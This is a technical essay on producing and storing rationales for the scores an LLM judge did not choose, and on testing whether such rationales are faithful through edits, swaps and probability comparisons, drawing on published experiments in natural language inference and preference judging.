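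For step 2, if a text fails the 0.90 test, a workable rule is to write rationales for the verdict, the most probable unchosen option, and any other option with a probability of at least 0.15. The 0.15 threshold is a convention, like the 0.90. If the pass mark is 4 and the judge is split between a 2 and a 3, the developer may also want a rationale for the 4, because the writer will ask about it.

### Two rationales for Essay 1

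The rule selects 3 and 4 for Essay 1, with probabilities of 0.46 and 0.38, which sum to 0.84. Dividing each by 0.84 gives 0.55 and 0.45, which is useful for comparing the two but easy to misread. A reader who sees "55%" may think the judge was more likely than not to give a 3, when the probability was 0.46. Rescaling also raises the mean from 3.32 to 3.45, because it drops more probability below 3 than above 4. The original probabilities should therefore be stored, along with the 0.16 that belongs to scores without a rationale.

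Suppose the essay argues for a longer school lunch break. Both of these rationales are made-up examples.

> **Score 3 (probability 0.46).** The thesis is clear from the first paragraph, and the essay keeps to it. But the claims about concentration and behaviour each rest on one anecdote, and the essay cites no sources. Two anecdotes do not meet the rubric's requirement for adequate evidence.

> **Score 4 (probability 0.38).** The thesis is clear, and each claim has a specific, relevant example from the writer's school. The essay cites no sources, but the rubric does not require them. It is not a 5 because it never discusses the cost of a longer school day.

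With only the first rationale, the writer would learn that the evidence is thin. The second rationale gives the same facts (a clear thesis, examples from school, no sources) but differs on whether such examples count as evidence. That difference gives the writer a specific point to raise in an appeal and shows the teacher which line of the rubric to clarify. The second rationale also mentions the missing discussion of cost, which the first leaves out because it does not need to explain why the essay is not a 5.

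This pair is tidier than most real ones would be. Even here, we can't conclude that the wording about evidence caused the split in the probabilities without a separate test of faithfulness.

### Forcing a score, supposing one, or asking for all of them

Forced decoding is the only variant that draws from the components of the original mixture, because the others change the prompt. Anyone who runs an open model can use it. With a commercial service, it works only if the interface can continue an unfinished reply, and Tsui could test only a few closed models this way. A developer can check for this feature by ending the forced text mid-word and seeing whether the reply completes the word. An interface without the feature may return an error, or it may treat the forced text as a finished message and start a new one. The second failure is easy to miss because the output still looks like a rationale.

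If a reasoning model has already reasoned its way to a 3, forcing a 4 puts a contradiction in its context. Most of the judges in Wu's experiments detected such contradictions when their own reasoning was still in the conversation. If the service allows it, the developer can switch reasoning off and also read the distribution with it off.

The second variant is a prompt such as "Suppose the score were 4. Explain why." It works with any service, but it presents the 4 as somebody else's idea. Kumaran and colleagues' small model defended an answer much less when they attributed it to another model, so a judge might likewise argue weakly for a supposed score or add that it would have given a 3. The developer should therefore use the same wording for the verdict ("Suppose the score were 3"). Otherwise the rationale for the 4 will sound more hypothetical than the one for the verdict, and a reader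 may mistake the difference in tone for a difference in merit.

A compromise is to place "Score: 4" in the conversation as the judge's completed reply and then ask for an explanation. This presents the score to the judge as its own, but the extra question still changes the context.

The cheapest variant asks for all the rationales in one reply. The judge reads the essay once, but each rationale after the first depends on the earlier ones:

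$$r_1 \sim p(r \mid x'), \qquad r_2 \sim p(r \mid x', r_1).$$

If the judge writes the rationale for a 3 first and focuses on evidence, it will probably focus on evidence in the rationale for a 4 too, even if it would have praised the structure in a fresh context. This can make the two rationales easier to compare, but it also means that the order of the scores affects the reasons. Two scores have only two possible orders to average over, while five have 120.

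A related experiment suggests that models differ in how well they handle several explanations at once, although it tested how they read explanations, not how they write them. In *Seeing the Big through the Small*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) used natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a statement is true, false or undetermined given a short text. They gave models four expert explanations per item, either all together or one at a time, and compared the resulting probabilities with the labels that 100 people had chosen. To cancel out order effects, the combined version needed all 24 orders, whereas the separate version needed only four prompts. They measured the difference from the human distribution by KL divergence, which is zero for a perfect match. For Mixtral, an open model, it was 0.382 with the explanations together and 0.245 with them apart. For Llama 3, the combined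 version was slightly better, at 0.235 against 0.243.

Writing each rationale in a separate context is the safer default. If a comparison of the two scores would help readers, the judge can write it afterwards using both rationales, and the originals remain available for checking.

### What the extra rationales cost

The first run produces the distribution and the rationale for the verdict, so each unchosen option requires one more run. Suppose the essay and rubric take up 1,000 tokens and a rationale 150. Each additional rationale then uses up to 1,150 tokens, or fewer if the system can reuse its processing of the shared prompt. If 2,000 out of 10,000 essays fail the 0.90 test and each gets one additional rationale, the number of runs rises from 10,000 to 12,000.

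Grouping rationale-first runs by verdict would take about seven runs for an essay like Essay 1. A developer with a few important cases might reasonably prefer that method and use forced decoding only for scores that none of the sampled runs gave.

### Ties and swapped orders

A comparison that allows a tie has three options, which makes six possible rationales across two presentation orders. A five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better" makes ten. The extra rationales for a long scale may not be worth writing. Wang and colleagues found that when Llama-3.1-8B gave an explanation before its choice, its accuracy on RewardBench was 74.2% with two options, 73.2% with three and 70.0% with five. Without the explanation, its accuracy fell from 68.6% with two options to 58.5% with five.

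If readers need the tie option, its rationale has to show what kind of tie it is. Two responses can be equally good for the same reasons, or one can be more accurate and the other clearer. Readers can't tell which from a rationale that only praises both responses.

The forced label has to refer to the same response when the order changes. If the prompt labels the responses by position, "the first is better" supports A in one order and B in the other, so a program that forces the same words in both orders will group rationales for opposite verdicts together.

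In the earlier example, the judge gave A a probability of 0.90 when A came first and 0.35 when it came second. A developer can check how position affects the rationales by having the judge write one for each response in both orders, which takes four runs. A strength that the judge credits to A in both orders is more likely to be a real reason than one it mentions only when A comes first. Having the judge write each response's rationale only with that response first would treat the two alike, but position bias would then favour both rationales, and the developer couldn't detect it from either.

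### Rankings

A ranking of $N$ texts has $N!$ possible orders, which is too many to write a rationale for each. A practical substitute is to find the places where the order could easily have been reversed and explain only those.

The probabilities at each place in the list make this possible. Let $p_r(i)$ be the probability that the judge puts text $i$ at rank $r$. To compare text $i$ with text $j$, Wang and colleagues start at the first place in the list and stop once the judge has placed either text. At each place they work out how much of the two texts' combined probability belongs to $i$:

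$$s_r = \frac{p_r(i)}{p_r(i) + p_r(j)}.$$

The mean of these shares is the preference for $i$. Suppose a judge ranks three texts, A, B and C. At the first place it gives A a probability of 0.50, B 0.45 and C 0.05, and at the second place it gives B 0.90 and C 0.10. The preference for A over B is 0.50/0.95, or 0.53. The preference for B over C is 0.90 at both places. Only the order of A and B is close, so the developer writes two rationales, one for A above B and one for B above A, instead of one for each of the six possible rankings. Seven texts have six neighbouring pairs, so the developer would need at most 12 rationales.

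These preferences contain some information about how close a pair is. When Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's rankings with human preferences on MT-Bench, using the probabilities instead of only the order reduced the mean squared error from 0.168 to 0.133, but lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. However, writing the list directly produced the most position bias of the listwise methods they tried. A pair may look decided only because of where the texts appeared in the prompt, so it makes sense to repeat the ranking with the texts shuffled before choosing which pairs to explain.

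### Explaining every label before choosing one

Systems that write an explanation for every possible answer are older than LLM judges. *NILE* (Kumar and Talukdar, 2020) trained three copies of GPT-2 on human explanations for natural language inference. One copy learned to explain why a statement follows from the text, another why it contradicts the text, and the third why the text doesn't settle whether it is true. For each new item, all three wrote an explanation. A separate model then read the explanations along with the item and chose the label.

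This system was 90.7% to 90.9% accurate on its test set, depending on the design of the second model. A comparable system that chose a label first and then attached that label's explanation reached 91.5%. Using the explanations to choose the label therefore lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The gap was larger on unfamiliar material, where accuracy was about 73% compared with 79%. When the second model saw the explanations without the item itself, it was 84% to 88% accurate on the original test set, so the explanations contained much, but not all, of the information needed for the choice.

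*NILE* used the explanations to reach a decision, whereas an LLM judge in the procedure above already has its distribution. The *NILE* results show that explanations written for each label can be useful for choosing a label, but not whether such explanations would represent the probabilities of a judge that had already chosen.

*Maieutic Prompting* (Jung, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) took this idea further for true-or-false questions. A model completed statements of the form "X is true, because ...", then explained those explanations in turn, producing a tree. A separate step looked for an answer that fitted the logical relations between the statements. On three benchmarks of commonsense reasoning, this was up to 20% more accurate than the best earlier prompting methods. The method assumes that some explanations are wrong and uses their inconsistencies to work out which. Writing one rationale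 per score doesn't provide this check, because the rationales for a 3 and a 4 can each be internally consistent.

### Strained reasons for improbable options

A judge can write a rationale for any option a developer forces on it, even a score of 1 for an essay that clearly doesn't deserve it. In *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanations*, Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023) had a version of GPT-3 explain how each label could apply to an item and then predict what share of people would choose that label. At least ten people had labelled each item and explained their choices.

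The researchers checked the explanations for 70 items and found at least one problematic explanation in 32 of them. They judged 29 explanations highly implausible, and seven misdescribed the text. One item paired a text in which a group made up a significant part of the poor population with the statement that members of the group are usually not poor. GPT-3's explanation for why the statement could be true was that the first fact implied the second. It then predicted a probability of 0.70 for "true", an option that none of the annotators had chosen.

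GPT-3 is obsolete, and newer judges would probably make fewer errors as crude as this. The instruction still encourages them to invent reasons, because it presupposes that a reason exists. Developers can avoid most of the problem by leaving out improbable options. They can also let the judge decline, for example by adding "if nothing in the essay supports this score, say so" to the prompt, as long as the prompt also included that sentence when the judge produced its distribution.

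A strained rationale is sometimes evidence against the option it supports. Kumar and Talukdar designed one version of their system to use such evidence. An explanation like "a dog is a cat", written in support of a statement, is good evidence against that statement. Likewise, if the best case a judge can make for a 5 is that the essay has a title, the reader has reason to doubt the 5. But this works only when the reader can see the weakness, and fluent writing may hide it.

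A single rationale may also leave out other reasons for the same option. In Jiang and colleagues' human explanations, people chose the same label for different reasons on 16 of 122 items. A judge that writes one rationale for a 4 might likewise have written a different one. Where the decision matters, sampling two or three rationales for each option would show whether the reasons are stable.

### When the judge reads its own rationales

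The experiments on inference give reasons to be careful about showing the judge its rationales for a 3 and a 4 and asking it to score the essay again.

In Jiang and colleagues' study, the labels with problematic explanations received a mean predicted probability of 0.19, while their share of human labels was 0.10. This fits the worry that a model assigns an option a higher probability after writing a rationale for it. But it is weak evidence that the bad explanations were responsible, because explaining first made GPT-3's predictions flatter in general. Their entropy, a measure of spread that can reach 1.10 with three labels, was 0.90 when the explanations came first and 0.58 when the model gave none. Flatter predictions raise most small probabilities, whatever the quality of the explanations. A direct test would compare the probabilities of the same labels with and without their explanations.

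The flattening had some benefit, because without explanations GPT-3 wrongly gave some label a probability of zero on 40% of items. But by another measure of distance from the human labels, neither method did much better than ignoring the item and giving every label a probability of one third. Explaining first scored 0.272, giving no explanation scored 0.284, and the equal split scored 0.285.

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *A Rose by Any Other Name*, ran an experiment closer to what a judge's developer would want. They had models write explanations for each inference label, put some of these back into the prompt, and measured the probabilities the model gave the three labels. One version of the prompt included one explanation per label. Another matched the labels that four experts had given the item, so if three experts chose "true", the prompt included three explanations for "true".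 The table shows the gap between the model's probabilities and the choices of 100 people, again as KL divergence.

| Explanations in the prompt | Llama 3 70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.259 | 0.265 |
| One from the model per label | 0.295 | 0.252 |
| From the model, matched to expert labels | 0.234 | 0.192 |
| From the experts themselves | 0.238 | 0.187 |

Giving the models one explanation per label moved Llama 3's judgments further from people's and GPT-4o's slightly closer. The researchers think the equal number of explanations probably caused Llama 3's shift, since three labels with one explanation each look equally well supported. If a judge reacts the same way, feeding back one rationale for a 3 and one for a 4 would push Essay 1's probabilities towards an even split, whatever they were before.

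Selecting explanations to match the expert labels worked about as well as using the experts' own explanations. But the selection also reveals how the experts voted, so part of the benefit may come from the votes. An LLM judge usually has no expert labels. Matching the number of rationales to its own distribution (for example, five for a score of 3 and four for a score of 4) would mostly repeat the judge's first opinion.

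The simplest precaution, described in step 1, is to read the probabilities before any rationale exists and not replace them afterwards. If the developer wants a second score, they should report it separately and give the rationales in both orders in the prompt.

### Taking both sides from the judge's reasoning

Some of the same researchers later criticised explanations written for a given label, including their own. In *Threading the Needle*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) object that the method needs human labels to select good explanations and encourages invented reasoning for implausible options. They add that it treats each label separately, so no explanation compares the labels.

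Their alternative starts from the reasoning a model writes before it answers. In one example, the question is whether Ash will feel relieved, accomplished or proud after retaking a failed test and redeeming themselves. DeepSeek-R1 discussed all three answers. It wrote that passing would bring relief from worry, but chose "accomplished" because of the effort involved. Another model then extracted the statements for and against each answer. To remove any paraphrased or invented text, a program replaced each statement with the closest matching clause in the original reasoning.

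The researchers tested the extracted statements by giving them to small models and asking the models to rank the answers. With supporting statements from DeepSeek-R1, the correlation between Qwen2.5-7B's rankings and people's rose from 0.50 to 0.61 on inference and from 0.55 to 0.65 on social questions like the one about Ash. Extracted statements also did better on nearly all measures than explanations that models wrote directly for each answer. Explanations written by people were still better on inference, with a correlation of 0.74.

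Statements against an answer were less useful than statements for it, and using them alone made the rankings worse. Chen and colleagues noticed that the models in *Threading the Needle* tended to be vague when rejecting answers and definite when supporting them. For option-conditioned rationales, this suggests asking what supports a 4 as well as what rules out a 3. However, the result comes from small models reading explanations and may not hold for people.

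An advantage of extraction is that it doesn't force an LLM judge to argue for any option. If the judge writes in its reasoning about Essay 1 that the examples are "specific enough for a 4", it produced that reason unprompted. But as with any rationale-first run, a single line of reasoning may barely mention the 4, and the developer needs access to the full reasoning, not a summary. When a reason for a 4 appears under both extraction and forced decoding, the developer has some assurance that the judge didn't invent it just because the reply began with a 4.

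### A judge that argues for either answer

The closest precedent with an LLM judge used the rationales as training data. In *Learning LLM-as-a-Judge for Preference Alignment*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2-7B to compare two answers to a question, and called the resulting judge Con-J. They sampled eight judgments per pair of answers, each with a rationale and a choice. Often all eight favoured the same answer, which left no opposing judgment to contrast with them. So they also told the model which answer was better, once truthfully and once falsely, and had it write a judgment to match. This is close to the "suppose the score were 4" variant, except that the prompt presents the choice as a fact and the model writes the rationale before stating the choice.

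Training then made the judgments with the correct choice more probable relative to those with the wrong one. On three private sets of comparisons, the hints made a clear difference to two:

| Accuracy (%) | Creative writing | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.6 | 63.4 | 61.7 |
| Trained without hints | 61.3 | 77.4 | 68.2 |
| Trained with hints | 72.4 | 85.0 | 70.1 |

A small judge can therefore produce arguments for an answer it would not have chosen, and those arguments are useful for training. Their usefulness doesn't show that they are good arguments, because training uses the arguments for the wrong answer as examples of what to avoid, and weak ones might work just as well. The hints also provided contrasting pairs for questions that otherwise had none, so some of the improvement may come from having more training data.

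The rationales became more accurate as training went on, but they agreed less often with the choice that followed. In one example, the judge compared two answers to an arithmetic problem, 700 metres and 475 metres. Its rationale described 700 as accurate and 475 as correct, and it then chose 475, which was right. When the rationale and the choice did not clearly agree, the choice was correct 59.9% of the time, compared with 85.0% overall. A developer who asks for a case for each option should therefore check that each rationale supports its own option. Another model can do this by identifying which score the rationale supports without seeing the score itself.

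### Adjacent scores with the same text

The labels in these experiments differ in kind. A case for "true" can hardly pass for a case for "false", and "relieved" isn't a weaker form of "proud". Scores of 3 and 4 differ only in degree, so the results don't show whether a judge can write usefully different rationales for them. It may write "a clear thesis, but the evidence could be stronger" for both. The second rationale then adds nothing, and the reader may wrongly conclude that the judge had no reason to hesitate between the scores.

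To help prevent this, the prompt can ask for a contrast by requiring the judge to name one feature of the essay that fits the given score better than the next score down, and one that keeps the essay from the next score up. This wording is part of the prompt, so the developer has to include it when reading the distribution.

Tone can reveal the score, which complicates checking the rationales for differences. If every rationale for a 4 begins with "This strong essay" and every one for a 3 with "This adequate essay", another model can match them to their scores perfectly without learning anything about the essays.

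Kumar and Talukdar encountered this problem in *NILE*. They replaced each explanation with one for the same label from a different item, which should have sharply reduced the system's accuracy. In a version trained without mismatched explanations, accuracy fell only from 91.6% to 88.1%, so the system had mostly ignored what the explanations said about the item. After they added mismatched explanations to the training examples, the same swap cut accuracy from 91.3% to 35.3%, about what guessing among three labels would give.

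A developer can use the swap to find generic rationales by showing a reader the rationale for a 4 from Essay 1 and the rationale for a 4 from another essay on the same topic, then asking which one belongs to Essay 1. The invented rationale above would pass because it mentions the examples from the writer's school and the missing discussion of cost, while "A clear thesis, but the evidence could be stronger" would fail. If the rationales for both scores fail, the writer is better off with one sentence saying that the judge was split between a 3 and a 4 and gave no specific reason for either.

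## Testing whether a rationale for an unchosen option is faithful

A rationale can be specific to its essay and still be pure advocacy. A judge forced to start with "Score: 1" will look for faults in Essay 1 and find some, because every essay has faults. It might write much the same thing if it had given the 1 a probability of 0.38. On this view, the rationale only shows what someone could argue for a 1, not why the judge gave the 1 a probability of 0.02 and the 4 a probability of 0.38. One judge in Wu's experiments argued for a response that it had just called unhelpful, so a judge can produce such a case.

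This is the most serious objection to option-conditioned rationales. The factorisation given earlier gives it some support, because ordinary decoding does not connect $p(r \mid x, y = 1)$ with $p(1 \mid x)$.

A rationale written on demand can still point to real features of the essay. The invented rationale for a 4 mentions examples from the writer's school, and the writer can find them on the page whatever led the judge to mention them. The developer also stores each rationale with its option's probability, so the text doesn't need to show how close the judge came to choosing that score. A reader who sees a rationale for a 1 next to "0.02" has good reason to give it little weight.

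That is enough to make the rationales worth writing, but a reader who sees "Score 4 (probability 0.38)" above a paragraph about school examples will naturally assume that the examples are why the judge gave the 4 that probability. That causal claim may be false even if every sentence in the paragraph is true.

The usual definition of faithfulness needs a small change here because the judge never decided on a 4. A rationale for a 4 can be called faithful to the extent that the features it cites for a 4 raise the judge's probability of a 4, and the features it cites against a 5 lower the probability of a 5. A developer can test both conditions by changing those features in the essay and checking how the probabilities change. None of the experiments below used option-conditioned rationales from an LLM judge, but they show how to run such tests and what can go wrong.

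### Edit the essay and read the probability again

1. Read the judgment distribution for the original essay and have the judge write a rationale for one score, such as a 4.
2. List the features that the rationale names, and note which way each should push the score.
3. Have a person, or a model other than the judge, change one of those features and nothing else.
4. Make a control edit of similar length in the same passage, leaving all the named features alone.
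5. Run the original verdict-first prompt on both edited essays in fresh contexts, without any rationale, and read the probabilities.
6. Repeat this for many essays, and for the rationales that explain the judge's actual verdicts.

The effect of the named feature on option $k$ is

$$\Delta_k = p(k \mid x_{\text{edit}}) - p(k \mid x_{\text{control}}).$$

Suppose that removing the school examples from Essay 1 lowers the probability of a 4 from 0.38 to 0.15, and that rewording a nearby sentence lowers it from 0.38 to 0.36. Removing the examples lowers the probability by 0.21 more than the rewording does, which is evidence that the examples supported the 4. If both edits lowered it to 0.15, the judge would be reacting to any change in that passage, and the test would provide no evidence about the examples.

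Rationales for unchosen scores should be compared with the judge's rationales for its verdicts. If the features named in cases for a 3 move the probability of a 3 no more than the features named in cases for a 4 move the probability of a 4, the judge's explanations are generally weak, and the objection about advocacy applies to the verdict too.

Testing a single essay provides little evidence, because the judge's probabilities vary between identical requests and any one edit may be clumsy. If the true effect averages 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.25 across essays, a developer needs about 50 essays for an 80% chance of detecting it.

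Because scores are ordered, an edit can have a large effect yet barely change the probability of a particular score. Suppose that adding sources and a discussion of cost changes Essay 1's distribution to 0.00, 0.01, 0.10, 0.40 and 0.49. The probability of a 4 rises only from 0.38 to 0.40, because probability shifts from 3 to 4 and also from 4 to 5. The probability of a 4 or higher rises from 0.42 to 0.89, and is the better measure for a feature that separates a 4 from a 3.

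### Why a change of verdict is too coarse a measure

Many tests of explanations only record whether an edit changes the model's answer. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, object that these tests count a shift from 49% to 51% as important and a shift from 1% to 49% as irrelevant. The problem is worse for unchosen options, since the probability of a rating of 1 could rise from 0.02 to 0.30 without 1 becoming the verdict. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) adds that if only changed answers count as failures, a model whose answers rarely change will get a nearly perfect score.

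Siegel and colleagues instead measure the shift in the whole distribution by the total variation distance,

$$\mathrm{TVD}(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_k |P(k) - Q(k)|,$$

where $P$ and $Q$ are the distributions before and after the edit. For the edit that added sources and a discussion of cost, it is 0.47. This is a good measure of how much an edit matters overall, but it does not show which score gained, so a test of the case for a 4 also needs the probabilities of the individual scores.

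They inserted a random adjective or adverb into a question, measured how much the model's probabilities changed, and checked whether its new explanation mentioned the word. This can reveal causes that an explanation leaves out, whereas the procedure above, which edits the features an explanation names, tests only those features.

An explanation could pass a test for omitted factors by mentioning everything. Llama 2 70B's explanations of multiple-choice answers left out 24.1% of the inserted words that changed the answer, compared with 29.3% for natural language inference. But the multiple-choice explanations tended to repeat large parts of the question, so they also mentioned many words that had no effect. The correlation between a word's effect and whether the explanation mentioned it was only 0.083, compared with 0.411 for inference. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation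 Faithfulness* (2026) therefore requires an explanation to mention a factor if and only if it influenced the decision. A case for a 4 that listed every feature of the essay would fail this standard, even though it would include the features that mattered.

Llama 2 is now very old, and Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) found in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* that, across 75 models, larger and more capable ones gave more faithful explanations. But even a good model's explanation could leave out what decided its answer. Qwen2.5-72B was given a text about a man sweeping the ground while another person entered a building, and had to decide whether it implied that the man was outdoors. It put 99.8% probability on "neutral". When the researchers changed "the building" to "the greyish building", it put 93.8% on "entailment" and explained that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors.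 That sounds reasonable, but the man was also sweeping the ground in the original text, so it doesn't explain why the answer changed.

Source labels and badges are good candidates for insertion when testing LLM judges because they should not affect the judgment. Tapwal and colleagues regard stability under such changes as necessary but not sufficient for reliable explanations. A judge can ignore every badge and still misreport which qualities of the essay influenced it.

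### When the edit has no effect

A rationale may still be faithful even if an edit that fixes its stated reason doesn't change the judgment. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* describes a family that was refused public housing because its assets exceed the limit. That reason is true, but the family also owns a suitable home, which is enough to disqualify it. If it reduces its assets and applies again, it will still be refused. In six of the seven rule systems in the paper, fixing a single correct reason was not enough to overturn at least 95% of the refusals that had two or more independent reasons.

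An essay can have the same problem. Weak evidence and poor organisation might each be enough to keep it from a 4, so adding sources would hardly change the probability of that score. A judge does not apply strict rules, so its probabilities will often move a little even then, but the shift may be too small to detect. The remedy is to edit the named features one at a time and then all together. If only the combined edit has an effect, the features' effects probably overlap, and the rationale may be faithful. The same applies to strengths, because if two strengths are each enough for a 4, the essay may still get a 4 when one is removed.

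### Supplying a fact that the model called missing

*Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026) reports the most relevant experiment. Six open models answered factual questions by choosing among candidates, each with a short profile. Each model then named a candidate it had ruled out and a fact missing from that candidate's profile. Rastogi added a sentence stating such a fact to the profile and asked the question again in a fresh prompt.

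In one case, the question was which of two films had the director who died later. Llama-3.1-8B chose *Nootrukku Nooru*, and its stated reason for ruling out *The Hole in the Wall* was that the profile did not mention the director's death. Rastogi took a sentence about a director's death from another candidate's profile, inserted the title *The Hole in the Wall*, and added the sentence to that film's profile. The sentence was false, but it supplied the missing information, and the model switched to *The Hole in the Wall*. Adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length to the same profile did not change the model's choice. Neither sentence changed the choice when Rastogi added it to the profile of a candidate that the model had not mentioned.

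The largest of three runs had three parts. Part A used three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and four candidates per question, Part B used three other models, and Part C used Part A's models with six candidates. The table gives the number of items on which only one of the two edits being compared made the model choose the edited candidate. The p-values are corrected for twelve comparisons.

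| Comparison | Part A | Part B | Part C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing fact against irrelevant sentence, rejected candidate | 25 to 7 (p = 0.021) | 10 to 6 (p = 1.00) | 32 to 15 (p = 0.149) |
| Missing fact against irrelevant sentence, unmentioned candidate | 17 to 6 (p = 0.243) | 13 to 4 (p = 0.245) | 22 to 5 (p = 0.017) |
| Irrelevant sentence, rejected against unmentioned candidate | 19 to 9 (p = 0.349) | 11 to 9 (p = 1.00) | 36 to 9 (p = 0.0008) |

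In Part A, the missing fact moved the choice to the rejected candidate more often than the irrelevant sentence did. The odds ratio is 25/7, or 3.57, with a 95% interval from 1.54 to 8.26. The result held when Rastogi left out any one of the three models. The absolute effect was small, a difference of 18 items out of roughly 380, or just under 5%.

Rastogi had designed the experiment to test a different effect: whether adding the same fact to a candidate the model had not mentioned would also shift the choice. In Part A, this comparison was not significant after the correction. In Part C it was, but only because of one model, Mistral-7B. No part of the run established the effect for both the rejected and the unmentioned candidate.

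The clearest result, in Part C, was unrelated to the stated reason. The same irrelevant sentence changed the choice more often when Rastogi added it to the rejected candidate. That candidate usually started with a higher probability, so a smaller disturbance might have been enough to change the choice, though Rastogi could neither confirm nor rule this out. An LLM judge may be similarly sensitive to any edit when two scores are close, which is why the control edit belongs in the same passage of the same essay.

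About 32% of the specific rejections claimed that a fact was missing when the profile contained it. A developer can catch these errors without running the judge again, so it makes sense to check a rationale's claims against the essay before testing whether those claims affected the judgment. The models named a missing fact on 72.5% of items when asked for one and on 20.8% when not asked, and their accuracy was almost the same either way. This partly supports the worry about advocacy, because option-conditioned rationales are also given on request.

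### Problems with the measurements

Rastogi also forced each model to answer with a single letter and read the probabilities. The probability for *The Hole in the Wall* was 0.055 before any edit, 0.079 with the missing fact and 0.089 with the irrelevant sentence. The irrelevant sentence raised the probability more, but only the missing fact changed the written choice. Across all the models, the probabilities and the written choices agreed in direction in all six comparisons between the missing fact and the irrelevant sentence, but disagreed in four of the six comparisons between candidates. Rastogi tested three explanations for the disagreement and found no support for any.

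When a judge starts its reply with a one-digit score, the written verdict and the probabilities come from the same token, so they are less likely to disagree. If the judge writes anything before the score, a developer should record both measures. The forced reading never worked for the reasoning model in Part B, which always started with a block of reasoning.

Other differences between the edits may explain part of the main result. The sentences with the missing fact fitted the text more naturally than the irrelevant ones. Among the one-third of items where the two sentences were closest in fluency, the odds ratio fell to 2.00 and was no longer statistically significant. The sentences with the missing fact also named another candidate more often, although the effect in Part A was larger on items where neither sentence did. Rastogi concludes that the experiment does not show whether the stated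 reason caused the original decision.

In 17.1% of the responses that Rastogi could check, an early version of the program that extracted the models' choices recorded the candidate that the model had just rejected. With that error, six of the twelve comparisons would have survived the correction instead of four. Anyone who runs the edit test on a judge should therefore read a sample of replies by hand before trusting the counts.

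### A rejected candidate is only an analogue

Each candidate in Rastogi's experiment has its own profile, and an experimenter can add a fact to one profile without changing the others. An experimenter can edit the losing response in a comparison in the same way. But a score of 4 has no text of its own, so the experimenter has to edit the essay, which affects the case for all five scores.

The size of the effect Rastogi found carries over to LLM judges less well than the method does. Rastogi's models explained why they had ruled a candidate out, whereas an option-conditioned rationale argues for its option. A judge might accurately describe what keeps an essay from a 4 but not what supports a 4, or the reverse. Checking whether a profile mentions a date of death is also easy, while it is much harder to find an edit that makes an essay's thin evidence adequate and changes nothing else.

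### Guess the probability from the rationale

The next test checks whether the rationale contains any information about how probable its option was. It adapts the earlier test of whether rationales track the judgment distribution.

1. Collect rationales for one score, such as a 4, from essays where the judge's probability of a 4 ranges from almost 0 to well above 0.5.
2. Remove the judge's actual verdict and all probabilities.
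3. Show a reader each essay, and ask how probable the judge considered a 4.
4. Show the reader the rationale for a 4 as well, and ask again.
5. Compare both sets of guesses with the true probabilities.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses a similar design. One model predicts a second model's answer to a follow-up question, first without the second model's explanation and then with it. As in the earlier test, only the amount by which the predictions improve counts in favour of the explanation.

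In this test, persuasion can be mistaken for information. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) found that ordinary plausible explanations shifted judgments about as much as deliberate persuasion did, even though the image, the question and the answer stayed the same. The paper distinguishes a general change in how readily a judge accepts answers from a change in its ability to tell good answers from bad ones, and the same distinction is useful here.

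Suppose a reader first guesses that the judge had a 0.25 probability of giving Essay 1 a 4 and a 0.15 probability of giving Essay 2 a 4. After reading a rationale for a 4 for each essay, the reader raises the guesses to 0.45 and 0.35. Both rationales were persuasive, but the guesses still differ by 0.10, so the reader is no better at telling the essays apart. If the guesses had instead changed to 0.35 and 0.05, the difference would have grown to 0.30, close to the true difference of 0.36. This would be evidence that the rationales contain information about the judge's probabilities.

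The test is worth repeating with phrases like "just about a 4" removed. If the improvement disappears, the information was in the hedging, not the reasons. The hedging could still help readers, but it would not answer the objection that the reasons themselves are advocacy.

A rationale that fails the edit test may still be useful, since readers can get the probability from the number beside the text. The test matters more for a developer who wants to claim that the features named in the rationale explain that number.

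### Write cases for scores the judge would almost never give

A simpler check is to write rationales for improbable options and compare them with rationales for probable ones. The rationales in both groups should be for the same score, because a case for a 1 and a case for a 4 would differ mostly in how harsh or generous they are. Essays 1 and 2 suit this comparison because a 4 had a probability of 0.38 for Essay 1 and 0.02 for Essay 2.

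The developer forces a score of 4 for many essays of both kinds, using the same prompt and length limit. Someone who does not know the probabilities then counts the false claims, the remarks that would fit any essay, and the rationales that switch to a different score partway through. If the prompt allows the answer that nothing supports the score, the judge should give it more often when the probability was 0.02.

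Readers can also see one rationale from each group, along with the essays, and pick the rationale whose score was more probable. Guessing would be right half the time, so with 100 pairs, about 60 correct answers would be reasonable evidence of a difference.

If nobody can find a difference, the objection is largely right about the text, and only the probabilities separate a serious case from an empty one. This would be a particular concern if a model later read the rationales to produce a new score, because weak rationales might inflate the probabilities of their options, as may have happened in Jiang and colleagues' study.

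### What common scores for rationales miss

The available measures of rationale quality do not test whether a rationale for an unchosen option is faithful. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, introduce MetaJudge, a framework that measures "rationale consistency". They break a human expert's explanation of a preference into separate reasons and have the LLM judge list its own reasons before its verdict. Another model then matches each of the judge's reasons to at most one of the expert's. The score is the average share of the expert's reasons that the judge also gave.

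In one example, an expert gave four reasons for preferring one of two sets of advertisements, which had to stay within 100 characters. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the same set as the expert. o3 counted the characters and matched three of the expert's reasons, while o3-mini praised the emoji and labels and matched none. The best of 19 models scored only about 0.4.

Comparing a judge's reasons with an expert's is a useful way to find judges that reach the right verdict for poor reasons. But it measures agreement with people, not what drove the verdict. A judge that favoured the longer response because of its length could score well by listing the reasons an expert would give, while a judge that accurately reported an unusual reason could score badly. One of the expert's four reasons favoured the losing advertisements, which had kept a phrase that the winning set left out. A high score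 may therefore require a judge to acknowledge the losing response's strengths, but it does not show how likely the judge was to reach the opposite verdict.

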